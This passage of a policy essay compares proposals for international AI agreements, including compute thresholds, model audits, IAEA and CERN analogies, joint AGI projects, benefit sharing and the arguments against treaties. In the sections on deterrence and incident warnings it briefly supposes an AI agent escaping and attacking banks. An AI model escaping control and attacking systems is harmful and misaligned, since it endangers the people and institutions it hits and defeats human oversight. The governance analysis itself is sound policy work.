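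The proposed treaty would leave its compute threshold to AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. Earlier proposals for international agreements suggested thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ to identify models with systemic risk. A threshold of 10²¹ would cover a great many ordinary models, while one of 10²⁵ would have missed DeepSeek-V3. Much of the treaty's effect would therefore depend on which threshold is chosen.

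Above the threshold, there would be three kinds of audit:

- The institutes or other public bodies would test the model at intervals during training, with some access to its inner workings.
- Accredited private firms could check the developer's information security, because a thief who copied a model could strip out its safeguards.
- Similar firms could check governance, including the developer's risk management and whether its staff take safety seriously.

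If an institute found the risk unacceptable, the state where the developer worked would have to ensure that development paused. Companies that rent out computing power would also have to identify their customers and report how much each one used. Members could check compliance through customs, energy and chip sales data, and through inspections, preferably by an international body.

The model audits are the hardest to rely on. Britain's own institute has said that its tests cannot certify a model as safe, and Scholefield and colleagues accept that current tests may miss dangerous abilities. Yet their treaty requires an institute to be convinced that the risk is acceptable. The institute might then approve nothing or everything, depending on how strict it is. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission aims to keep a new reactor's chance of core damage below one in 10,000 per year, but nobody can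 yet calculate a comparable figure for a frontier model.

Governments may also let only their own testers look deeply into their companies' models, so members would have to accept each other's results. The British and American institutes have tested models together, which is encouraging, but they are close allies. China had no official national institute when Scholefield and colleagues wrote, although five Chinese organisations together did similar work. Washington would take little reassurance from a Chinese tester clearing a Chinese model, and Beijing would take just as little from an American tester clearing an American one.

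MIRI's team would regard these conditions as too weak, because it thinks no regulator yet knows how to tell whether a superintelligence would be safe. But the conditional treaty's limits could change with the evidence, and governments would have to give up much less at the start.

### The nuclear inspectorate as a model

Both designs borrow from the IAEA, which inspects nuclear facilities to check that countries are not diverting material to weapons. OpenAI has also suggested it as a model. Brundage, who supports the idea, writes in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* (2025) that such a body would need access to the largest data centres and a reputation for sticking to the facts. He thinks chips may be easier to monitor than nuclear material because one company, TSMC, makes most advanced chips and another, ASML, makes the machines TSMC needs, whereas there are nine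 nuclear powers.

Digital Watch's *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?* summarises the objections to modelling an AI body on the IAEA: AI is intangible, private companies dominate it, and nobody has established how it would destroy the world. The first objection applies strongly to a trained model, which a thief can copy, but much less to the chips that train it. Private ownership is not a decisive difference, since governments already place inspectors inside commercial nuclear plants.

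Brundage's own doubts are more serious. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, even though hardly anyone disputed the IAEA's main findings. The dispute was over whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, which is much harder for inspectors to establish than how much uranium it has enriched. An AI inspectorate might likewise track the ten largest data centres and still not know whether a company had switched off a safety feature to speed up its research.

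Inspectors might also have very little time. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep Iran about a year away from a bomb, so that others could respond if it broke the rules. Brundage thinks some dangerous changes to an AI system might take only hours or even seconds, although others could take months. By MIRI's figures, a site with 100,000 H100s could pass the banned threshold in about three hours, while a challenge inspection allows the host 24 hours. Permanent monitoring of large sites therefore matters much more than surprise visits.

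Some people would prefer to model cooperation on CERN. In online debate, supporters of an inspectorate have replied that a "CERN for AI" can mean very different things. It could mean pausing frontier development and merging the leading companies into one project, which might make AI safer but which those companies would fiercely resist. It could mean a new public laboratory, which without a pause would lag behind the companies and add another competitor. Or it could mean a centre for safety research with no power over anybody. These supporters argue that enforcement and political will are missing, so governments should first agree on red lines that no developer may cross and then set up an agency to check compliance.

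People concerned with AI safety may already have moved from the CERN idea to the IAEA idea, as one response suggests, but the laboratory remains popular in European industrial policy, where it promises some independence from foreign companies. The two ideas can also be combined. Belfield's plan does this, and its joint project would centralise frontier training, according to the Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI*. Even critics of the laboratory might support one that came with a real pause, and a pause would achieve little in the long run unless somebody used the time for safety research.

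*If Anyone Builds It* notes that governments set up the IAEA in 1957, more than a decade before the NPT gave it the job of checking that treaty's limits. Nuclear history therefore does not clearly support agreeing on limits before creating the agency, and an AI body could likewise start with modest duties and take on inspections later. The NPT also paired its restrictions with a promise to share peaceful nuclear technology. ICT4Peace (2026) wants AI agreements to include a similar bargain. In MIRI's version, members could keep large chip clusters if they were supervised, while other countries could not buy the chips.

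### Disclosure as a first stage

The early steps of the staged path in MIRI's draft look much like a minimal treaty. The United States and China would begin by sharing information about AI developments, tracking chips and research, and declaring some of what they found. They would also go beyond disclosure by promising not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

In the second stage, the two governments would open secure channels between officials and confidentially disclose their most consequential AI systems every year. They would report each system's purpose, capabilities and hardware, and the locations of their data centres, but would not hand over model weights or algorithms. They would also pool some resources and warn each other before starting very large training runs. The two countries would negotiate limits only in the third stage, while testing ways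 to check chip use.

The team calls the stages a hypothetical scenario, so it does not exactly recommend starting this way. The annotations on the earlier draft are more openly sceptical and advise against smaller steps that leave AI research running for now, because the situation is "already clearly out-of-hand" and might not become clearer in time.

The historical precedents also support a minimal treaty less than they first appear to. The team observes that treaties restricting weapons often begin with declarations, and cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, whose members listed their large warships and the tonnage of each. But that treaty also limited the ships and required many of them to be scrapped. Countries declared their fleets as part of a bargain about how many ships they could keep, so the example does not show that they would have supplied the same information without limits.

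### The minimalist reply

An obvious objection is that governments will not sign either treaty soon. MIRI's team agrees that the political will does not exist, and Scholefield and colleagues say that an agreement may require the public and policymakers to see the risk differently. Even then, negotiation would take time. The United States and the Soviet Union needed nine years of on-and-off talks to conclude the START treaty on nuclear weapons in 1991. A treaty on incident reports could be working long before a treaty on chip inspections was ready to sign.

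Inspection is also intrusive. MIRI's team lists leaks of sensitive information, the loss of the American lead in AI and a risk of authoritarian misuse among the drawbacks of its plan. It tries to limit these by barring inspectors from removing data and allowing lighter physical access at sensitive sites, but it doesn't claim to eliminate them. A minimal treaty also raises the problem of how much a state can safely show its rivals, although a short report reveals far less than an on-site inspection of a data centre.

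Bayer, whose treaty would leave enforcement to its members, adds that bans can drive an activity underground. She compares restrictions on frontier models to American alcohol prohibition and zero-tolerance drug policy, which she says produced neither control nor transparency. The comparison fits frontier training poorly, because people can make alcohol at home but cannot easily hide 100,000 chips and the power supply they need. It fits better as training becomes cheaper, which is why MIRI's team wants to restrict research. Smugglers already bring chips into China, which also shows that people can evade hardware controls.

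Bayer herself accepts part of the case for inspection. After comparing international organisations, she concludes that only those that control a bottleneck, as the International Monetary Fund does with its loans, can compel cooperation. She therefore favours controlling access to APIs. She also concedes that controls on chips or frontier models could be partly effective. If she is right about bottlenecks, an organisation that only collected reports would have little power over a member that stopped sending them.

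The two sides disagree most about delay. Minimalists can argue that an imperfect agreement now is better than a strong one that arrives too late. MIRI's team answers that waiting makes a strong agreement harder to enforce, because chips spread, training gets cheaper and governments may build secret facilities. There is time to begin with reports and add inspections later if superintelligence is decades away, but if it is a few years away, governments could spend those years negotiating the exchange of information while companies build it.

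Even so, advocates of inspection have reasons to want some disclosure now. Scholefield and colleagues call incident reporting crucial, because people may support strict rules only after seeing actual harm. For MIRI's plan, registers of chips and data centres would be more useful, since inspectors could later compare them with what they find. A minimal treaty that covered only incidents might help build support for limits, but it would give future inspectors very few records to check.

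## The case for pooling development or sharing benefits

Limits can slow a race, but each country still develops AI on its own, and countries outside the race gain little from the limits except safety. Some people therefore want states to develop AI together or share what it produces.

"CERN for AI" can mean either a laboratory that studies safety or a project that builds the most advanced systems. Benefit sharing, in which leading countries give others compute, access to models or part of the income, needs no laboratory. A government could sensibly support one of these three and oppose the other two.

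### A joint laboratory for safety research

Chatham House, a policy institute in London, discusses a laboratory that would research AI safety without building its own frontier models. Governments would contribute money, data centres and researchers. Companies would have to provide privileged access to their best models and the data behind them, which is harder to get than the governments' contributions.

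CERN suggests how states could run a joint AI project. Each of its 23 members sends two delegates to the council, one representing the government and one the country's scientists. But each member has only one vote, and most decisions need a simple majority, so no member can dominate. The council was also able to suspend Russia's observer status in March 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

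Companies have little reason to pay for safety work that helps everybody, such as robustness tests, auditing tools and datasets for finding harmful biases. A duty to disclose might show that nobody had done this work, but would not fund it. A shared laboratory would fund this work and give researchers from countries with little compute somewhere to work.

Its main weakness is that it would depend on the companies it studied. Without the best models, its staff would hear about new problems late, and good researchers might prefer to work where those models are. Companies that supplied the models could gain influence over the research, and would also worry about theft.

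Chatham House points out that aerospace companies must share information to meet safety requirements, while AI companies have mostly made voluntary promises. A joint laboratory would depend on such information, so a treaty that obliged governments to collect it from AI companies would make the laboratory more useful.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that joint safety research "might succeed even if other initiatives fail", because no state gains when a rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, the locks that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because a stolen or misused Soviet warhead would have endangered Americans too.

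The example supports sharing safety methods but suggests that states can do so without a joint laboratory. The United States passed the information on itself, and Rendall and colleagues say that even one country's research could make every country's practices safer. Members of a minimal treaty could publish such methods even if the treaty didn't require it.

Safety methods can also be dangerous to share. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) gives the example of research that gets the same ability out of a smaller, easier-to-control model. Anyone who applied the technique to the largest models might make them much more capable. The paper proposes a consortium that would vet its research before sharing it, even with scientists from member countries.

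### One project to build the most advanced systems

Besides doing safety research, that consortium, MAGIC, would be the only organisation in the world allowed to train models above a compute threshold, which Hausenloy and colleagues suggest setting at 10²⁴ operations. Members would ban larger training runs on their territory and make cloud companies enforce the ban. They would also refuse to export advanced chips, or the designs and machines for making them, to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

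The consortium's scientists would begin by trying to match existing models using designs they could prove safe. They would build more capable models only after succeeding at this, and if the proof failed they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. They would work in separate teams on computers cut off from the internet, in a neutral country such as Singapore, and could go to prison for leaking secrets. Members would share the results equitably. The first results to be shared would probably be scientific and medical discoveries made with specialised systems, since discoveries cost almost nothing to pass on.

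A single shared project would end the race to develop AI because no competing projects would remain. Reporting cannot do this, since two countries may keep racing even if each knows exactly how fast the other is moving. Members would also avoid each paying to train similar models.

MAGIC has a monopoly only if the ban works everywhere else. It therefore needs nearly everything that an inspectorate needs, plus a secret laboratory. Its threshold, which MIRI's team later chose for its own ban, is also now so outdated that governments would have to halt an existing industry to enforce it. Hausenloy and colleagues deliberately leave political feasibility aside and offer MAGIC as one possible scenario.

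Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) comes with a draft treaty in plain English. Its author, the philosopher William MacAskill, models his plan on Intelsat, the international consortium that built the first global network of communications satellites. He expects many of the details to be wrong, but thinks concrete proposals are easier to criticise.

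The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the chip supply. They would contribute money, goods or services, and the project would hire one or more existing AI companies to do the work. Other countries and very large companies could buy in later. MacAskill wants China to join but assumes the United States would not accept it as a founder. He leaves Taiwan out of the founders to make Chinese membership more likely.

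Members would need the project's approval to train any model with more than 10²⁷ operations. Overseers would also check that nobody was giving such a model the ability to automate much of AI research. The 10²⁷ threshold is a thousand times MAGIC's. By MIRI's figures, 100,000 H100 chips would need nearly four months to reach it, so companies could do a great deal of work outside the project.

The two plans also differ on speed. MAGIC would go slowly from the start, while MacAskill wants training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt, so that the project would be far enough ahead to pause for a few months at the most dangerous moments. He accepts that the larger runs would bring AGI sooner.

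The project's leaders might build up a lead and then decline to use it for safety work. Rendall and colleagues raise this problem against an earlier argument for a purely American lead, noting that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would have safe goals. An international project would at least give other governments a say, though how much would depend on the voting rules.

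### Who would control the joint project

MacAskill divides ownership as follows.

| Owner | Share | Right to vote |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Reserved for all countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear |
| Later investors, including companies | 23% | Countries only |

Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or what values to give it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. The United States would have to persuade at least five of the other eight founders, and those eight could not make a major decision without the United States.

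The draft treaty is weaker than this because it requires two-thirds of votes but not the founders' consent. Shares that companies buy carry no votes, so if companies bought the whole 23%, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5%. If members counted only voting shares, that would just exceed two-thirds, and the United States could make every major decision alone. A government negotiating such a treaty would do well to restore the requirement for the founders' consent.

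MacAskill also proposes physical safeguards in case the United States tries to seize the project once AGI exists. Half of the computing power would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding member could use kill switches to shut down the data centres. The project would encrypt the model's weights and divide them so that nobody could use them without the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. In a footnote to Forethought's edition of the note, *An international project to develop AGI*, he admits that the United States might refuse the kill switches. In a milder version, each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy only those.

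Countries outside the project would be in good standing if they avoided unapproved training above the threshold and did not attack members. They would get cheap access to some models, a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries in bad standing would lose all AI-related trade. Countries would split half of the reserved 10% equally and the other half in proportion to population, so even India would get only about 1% of the project.

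### Sharing with countries that are behind

The payments to non-members in MacAskill's plan are a form of benefit sharing. Countries can also share benefits without a joint project. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) distinguishes three things that a leading country or company could share.

The most ambitious form of benefit sharing is to share the means of making AI, including compute, trained staff, data and knowledge of training methods. A country that received these could build systems for its own languages and needs, and would rely less on foreign companies. But each of these resources is worth much less without the others. Chips are of limited use without engineers, whom a country may struggle to keep. In 2022, only about a fifth of the AI researchers who had trained in India stayed there.

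Sharing access to finished systems is easier. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month, at least a fifth of average income per person in low-income countries, so subsidies or lower prices could substantially widen access. But about a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access and would gain little from a cheaper subscription.

Money is the most flexible benefit to share, because recipients can spend it on what they need. Companies could give away part of their profits, or a public body could collect and distribute the money. The World Internet Conference suggests AI development funds run through the UN, the World Bank and regional development banks. Shareholders would probably resist large transfers. Dennis and colleagues note that redistributing the income from a single technology on this scale would be unusual.

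Benefit sharing could give weaker states a reason to join an agreement and comply with it. Dennis and colleagues compare it to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that promoted civilian nuclear technology while trying to contain the military risks. Access to AI could likewise depend on accepting safety rules. A treaty that only requires reporting provides no comparable reward to offer or withdraw.

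A promise to share could also make a race less intense if countries believe it, because a country that expects a decent share has less to fear from losing. But the effect depends on what is shared. Dennis and colleagues cite models of AI competition in which sharing technology makes a race worse. Sharing technology narrows the gap, so the country that is behind has a better chance of winning and may enter a race it would otherwise have stayed out of. Sharing income should carry less of this risk, unless the recipient spends it on chips.

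Donors usually keep control of the benefits they share. Cloud computing and API access appeal to a cautious donor because it can reduce or withdraw them, but a country whose hospitals or ministries depend on them is open to pressure. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country whose benefits suddenly stop may be worse off than if it had never received any. Chips in the recipient's territory would give it more independence, but the donor would have less control over how people used them.

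China and the United States, the two leading countries in AI, already use benefit sharing to win support from other countries. China names shared benefits as a principle of its Global AI Governance Initiative, and the United States pledged $100 million through a partnership to widen access in developing countries. They share benefits with each other much less often. In January 2025, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were available in most countries but not officially available in China.

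The wide availability of these products also supports the objection that benefit sharing is redundant because companies want customers everywhere. This objection is more convincing for chatbots than for compute or profits. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with low-risk help, such as internet infrastructure and AI applications for development, while governments discuss larger bargains.

### Pooling among the countries that follow

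Countries behind the leaders can also pool resources with each other. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that mid-sized economies build frontier models together. The partners would combine compute, staff and specialised data, share the expensive first stage of training, and aim for industries that want reliable systems under their own control. The Paris Peace Forum, which also published the blueprint, puts the American share of the world's AI compute at about 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at 5%.

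Seven European countries began something similar in December 2026, when they launched EFAI, a non-profit frontier laboratory. It will combine public computing time with €800 million that private partners have promised over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over €1 billion and an expected start in the second quarter of 2027.

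EFAI's private funding comes to €160 million a year. Google spent $191 million on compute for one older model, Gemini Ultra, according to Dennis and colleagues, and MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade. EFAI could do useful research on its budget, but it would need far more money to match the leading developers. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht complains that European institutions turn grand ambitions into underfunded research subsidies. He adds that a serious attempt would have to withstand American coercion and a backlash from voters at home.

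A project of this kind solves a different problem from MAGIC. It may give its members more independence and bargaining power, but they would be joining the race. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* reports that Emmanuel Macron said "we can win this race" at that week's Paris conference of European leaders. If the danger comes from competition, another well-funded competitor could make it worse. MacAskill sees one way it might help, since the threat of a rival project could persuade the United States to accept partners.

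### What pooling would cost, and how its advocates reply

Nearly every form of pooling would give more people access to dangerous models or the inputs needed to build them, and a project with staff from many countries is harder to protect from spies. Hausenloy and colleagues would let every country join the ban and share the benefits, but would admit only vetted experts to the most sensitive research. This helps with security, although the excluded countries would have to trust a laboratory whose work they could not see.

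A single project also concentrates power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers whether the first AGI project could become a world government in practice, without anyone having voted for one. It concludes that a coalition of democracies should run the project under temporary rules, and that countries outside it should receive large benefits and credible assurances of their sovereignty. MacAskill's draft would replace its own arrangements within five years of AGI, or in 2045 if that came first, but whoever controlled AGI by then might be able to refuse.

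Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* better answers the objection that one project would stifle everyone else. In it, MacAskill argues that a project should restrict only the most dangerous capabilities and speed up helpful ones. Hausenloy and colleagues would similarly leave specialised systems, such as those for reading medical scans, outside their proposed monopoly. They concede that centralising safety research could slow it, because several groups trying different methods would probably learn faster, and suggest that a network of fewer than ten laboratories might be a compromise.

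Members would also argue about shares. CERN's rule of one vote per country would give New Zealand as much say as the United States, which the United States would be very unlikely to accept for AGI. MacAskill's rule gives two-thirds of the ownership to nine countries with about a tenth of the world's population. He calls this unjust to most people but possibly the only feasible way to get any international control. The MAGIC proposal calls for an equitable division but gives no formula, so members would still have to negotiate their shares.

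Large scientific projects are also slow. More than 10,000 scientists and engineers worked for a decade on CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Chatham House argues that an AI laboratory could start much sooner because it can add chips and servers in stages, though it would still have to obtain scarce chips. A small founding group would also save time, and MacAskill cites Intelsat as an example.

The hardest problem is persuading the leading country to join. After the Second World War, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under an international authority, and the Soviet Union refused. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI monopoly to meet some of the same obstacles. President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", a view that gives the leading country little reason to share the benefits.

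MacAskill answers that his plan would let the United States keep most of its control while other countries shared the cost, sent talented people and guaranteed it first access to chips. If that failed, the partners could threaten to withhold chipmaking machines or sell them to China. He admits that such threats go far beyond what governments would consider today, but thinks this could change if they believed AGI was close. He has also become more hesitant about the idea. He now thinks it more likely that AI's self-improvement will be fairly muted and that ordinary commercial incentives will produce safe systems, either of which would weaken the case for such a project.

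A joint safety laboratory would require much less of the leading country, which could keep its companies, chips and models. It is therefore the most realistic of these proposals between rivals, but it would also do the least to stop them racing.

### The three approaches compared

The inspected-limits column describes a treaty like the one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. That paper also predicts costs to industry and financial markets. The times are rough estimates based on the precedents, and an AGI project has no close precedent.

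| | Minimal treaty | Inspected limits | Pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What members give up** | Some secrecy | Freedom to build above the limit, privacy at data centres, some growth | Money, compute or staff; for a joint AGI project, also independent frontier development |
| **What they gain** | Warnings and a clearer view of rivals | Some assurance that rivals are not building dangerous systems | Shared research, a say in a joint project, or access and income |
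| **Who must join** | Countries with frontier developers | The United States and China, and in time any country with large chip clusters | Any willing group for a laboratory; the leading country for an AGI project; at least one rich donor for benefit sharing |
| **Time to set up** | Months, if governments are frightened enough | Probably years | Months to a few years for a laboratory or fund; unknown for an AGI project |
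| **What failure looks like** | Late or false reports while the race continues | A secret project, or a blocked inspection followed by collapse | An irrelevant laboratory, a project that one country captures, or benefits that stop when recipients depend on them |

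## The case against any AI treaty between rivals

Some critics would reject all three approaches, at least between the United States and China. One group thinks China would use any AI agreement to gain an advantage. Another wants countries to be open about their AI development, but would leave this voluntary. Both wrote mainly about agreements stronger than a minimal treaty, so some of their objections do not apply to one that only requires reports.

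### Why a duty to report might favour China

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), Dodge and Hochberg argue that a treaty would in practice bind only one side. American companies would more or less obey it, because American law backs treaties, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. They also think China wants AI arms control because it is behind in models and chips, and would gain if others slowed down while it sped up.

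The first point still matters for a minimal treaty, though the second hardly does, since nobody would have to slow down. Suppose both countries had to declare their largest training runs. An American company that lied could face prosecution, and an employee or a journalist might expose it, while a Chinese company that lied on the party's orders would have much less to fear. Beijing would then receive mostly true reports and control what Chinese companies reported to Washington.

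Dodge and Hochberg do not expect verification to solve this, because the same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign with no change that an inspector could see. They also say that past arms control restricted what the United States could learn about the weapons it covered, while a country that ignored the rules learned more. They expect China's World AI Cooperation Organization to spread technology to China and its allies, much as Atoms for Peace helped some countries' nuclear weapons programmes. This is a good objection to benefit sharing, but it does not apply to a minimal treaty, which transfers no technology.

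*Why Arms Control Must Fail* (Trachtenberg 2025) makes a broader argument about nuclear weapons. Trachtenberg is a former Pentagon official who, like Dodge, works at the National Institute for Public Policy. He thinks the United States wants to preserve the present world order while China and Russia want to overturn it, so they have no shared idea of stability on which to base a treaty. He quotes the strategist Colin Gray's remark that arms control works best when needed least. The United States could easily reach arms control agreements with Britain and France, but it doesn't need any. Trachtenberg also doesn't think more transparency about weapons would reconcile Moscow or Beijing to an order they dislike.

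One of his examples is the Open Skies Treaty, which he says President Trump left because of Russian violations. Rivals may therefore cheat even when a treaty requires only openness. But the United States noticed the violations and left, so the cheating did not deceive it.

Mahmood (2026), in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, claims that two countries have agreed on strategic arms control only when they were equals or when one had concluded that it could not win. This is a newspaper columnist's generalisation, and it concerns limits on arms rather than narrower cooperation. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up their hotline in 1963, years before the treaties he cites.

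Some of the imbalance would also come from one country being ahead, because the leader would have more to report whatever its political system. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a hypothetical agreement in which China does much more of the monitoring than the United States, because the United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips.

Openness could favour America, because China can already learn a good deal from American companies' publications and the American press. Washington might therefore learn more than Beijing from honest reports by both sides. Former American officials quoted in Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, expected safety talks to give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. *MAD problem*, a press article, reports that some people in China worry that sharing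 safety data is a ruse to obtain Chinese secrets. The two sides cannot both be right about who would gain the advantage, but either side's fear could be enough to prevent an agreement.

### Export controls, deterrence and national rules

Instead of a treaty, Dodge and Hochberg want the United States and its allies to develop AI as fast as possible and deny China, Russia, Iran and North Korea the means to do the same. They would restrict chips, cloud computing, software, designs and the movement of skilled people. They cite estimates that the West's hold on the key inputs has a half-life of five to ten years, and think good policy could make it ten.

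They admit that the present controls have gaps. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes a further problem that stricter enforcement would not fix. Better algorithms weaken controls on chips, just as they would weaken limits on training.

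It is somewhat inconsistent to believe that export officials could keep track of computing power but inspectors never could. The two jobs differ somewhat, since export controls can be useful if they only slow a rival down, while inspectors enforcing a ban must catch nearly every serious breach. Still, a government that could track chips well enough to make Dodge and Hochberg's policy work could also check some of a rival's reports.

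Trachtenberg would rely on deterrence, and he accepts regular communication with rivals as long as it does not become a negotiation. But deterrence works only against deliberate acts, so it cannot stop a model from escaping by accident. It also makes confusion about the cause more dangerous, because the victim might retaliate for an attack that nobody ordered. Anyone who relies on deterrence therefore has a reason to want warnings of accidents as well.

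McGuire, who led US–China AI policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, comes closer to accepting a minimal arrangement. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before the Beijing summit of May 2026, he called for talks limited to safety, alongside much tighter export controls. He estimated that China was eight months behind the United States and that tighter controls could widen the gap to 18 or 24 months. China might then accept a serious agreement and keep to it, he argued, because it would fear what superior American AI could detect and do in response.

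He is cautious partly because of talks in 2024, when, by his account, the United States sent technical experts and China sent diplomats who complained about export controls. But a larger American lead might not make China more cooperative. *MAD problem* cites Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, who says that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior rival. A country that is falling further behind might also take more risks to catch up.

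National regulation would not depend on China's cooperation. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, supports talks between the two countries, but the core of his plan could work without them. Auditors would test models before release for cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss-of-control risks. Cloud providers and sites such as Hugging Face, where developers download models, could not host a Chinese model that had not passed. This could keep a dangerous model off American servers, but it would give Washington no information about an accident in a Chinese laboratory.

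### Whether the objection applies to incident warnings

The lopsidedness argument is strongest for reports that reveal how powerful a country's AI is. If the United States honestly declares its largest training runs and China does not, China learns how far behind it is while the United States learns nothing. The argument is weaker for warnings, which can help the recipient whatever the sender's motives. If China warned that an AI agent had escaped and was attacking banks, American banks could protect themselves, even if China only wanted to avoid the blame.

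An unequal exchange can also leave a country better off. Suppose the United States sent ten honest warnings and received two. It would still be better off than with no exchange if the two helped it more than sending the ten hurt it. Warning that an agent has escaped may do the sender little harm, while describing an unrepaired flaw in software that American hospitals use could do a great deal. Formal models of monitoring between rivals cover this kind of harm in more detail.

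A recipient could still lose in two ways. China might send a false alarm to make American companies shut down a useful system, or Washington might relax its own monitoring because it had heard nothing and assumed all was well. The second danger seems more serious because staying silent is easier than inventing an incident.

The Soviet Union took nearly three days to disclose the Chernobyl accident, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). Western governments were indignant, but they still negotiated a convention with Moscow on notification of nuclear accidents. States should keep monitoring their rivals independently, because a rival's warning may help but can't be relied on.

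Warning agreements have also survived periods of very bad relations. In early 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, and the two countries stopped exchanging twice-yearly data on their arsenals. Russia still promised to keep notifying the United States of missile tests under a 1988 agreement, as the Westmeath Examiner's *Russia pledges to continue missile test notices under Cold War-era deal* reports. When New START expired in February 2026, a Russian military analyst quoted in TASS's *Russia, US should maintain exchange of ICBM launch notifications* called such notices essential.

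Missile tests are well suited to a notification agreement because early-warning systems can detect a launch, and an unannounced one might look like an attack. Russia therefore gains little by hiding a test and makes itself safer by announcing it. An AI agent's attack on foreign networks is somewhat similar, since the victims will probably notice and may blame the government of the country the agent came from. But a near miss inside a laboratory is harder for other countries to detect, so a secretive government would have every reason to stay quiet about it.

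Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes the US–China incident channel as a confidence-building measure, not arms control. The channel is voluntary, nobody verifies the messages, and it does not change the balance of AI power. One could therefore accept everything Dodge and Hochberg say about broken limits and still support the channel. But their argument raises doubts about turning it into a treaty, because a legal duty that only American courts would enforce might do little to improve China's warnings.

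### Openness without a treaty

The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues for voluntary transparency in her chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), published by the research organisation RAND. She contends that uncertainty about rivals' AI is more dangerous than the AI itself. She draws on Robert Jervis's account of the security dilemma, in which each side's defensive preparations alarm the other. AI makes this worse because outsiders can count missiles but not improvements in private code and data. She would therefore rather see countries reach AGI quickly and visibly than spend years guessing about each other.

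Governments and companies would build their own AI systems to simulate crises, for example by forecasting the likely effects of a blockade. They would agree on protocols for stress-testing the systems, choosing the assumptions and presenting the results, but nobody would have to take part or hand over a system. Kreps hopes that leaders who saw similar forecasts would be less likely to misread each other. Developers could make progress in AI visible by publishing test results and the scale of their training, and outsiders could check some of this by tracking compute and energy use.

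She contrasts this plan with a single AGI under UN control, which she considers politically and technically implausible. That comparison is not an argument against a minimal treaty, because its members could adopt the same protocols and still build their own systems. She wants participation to stay voluntary mainly because that is more flexible than a "rigid, top-down" agreement and nobody has to give up control.

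In the same volume, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that military and civilian AI are too closely entangled for ordinary arms control, because inspectors would see too many military and economic secrets. As an alternative, they propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognisable, for example through watermarks or special hardware. Companies would join partly to keep access to valuable markets. The cartel would demand more than voluntary openness but would not need a universal treaty.

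Kreps concedes that a country may lose out if it discloses its work and its rival does not. She describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries would be better off if both disclosed, but each may do better by hiding its work, whatever the other does. Democracies might publish test results to show restraint or build alliances, while China might decide that secrecy gives it an advantage.

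Her answer is to proceed in small steps that others can verify. This limits the damage, because a country can stop as soon as its rival fails to reciprocate. But the country has to know whether the rival has reciprocated honestly, and under a voluntary scheme the rival can refuse the necessary checks.

In his chapter, Brundage disagrees with Kreps about speed, arguing that competition already makes companies cut corners on safety. Companies used to hold some models back for many months before release, but by 2025 they often gave outside testers only days or weeks. The volume's editors ask whether the same pressure would make transparency less likely, which would undermine Kreps's hope for a race that is both fast and open.

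### When openness becomes costly

Companies' voluntary disclosures give some idea of the answer. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by academic researchers, scores AI companies out of 100 on what they reveal about their main models. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, and the French company Mistral's fell from 55 to 18.

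The researchers had made the criteria stricter, so the fall exaggerates the change. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) notes that the average was still four points higher than in 2023. But some companies clearly did disclose less. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, and Google was late with its documents on Gemini 2.5 despite publicly promising to release them.

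The index also found that the industry revealed little about training compute, one of the signals Kreps wants rivals to watch. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers of frontier models also rarely publish results on responsible AI benchmarks.

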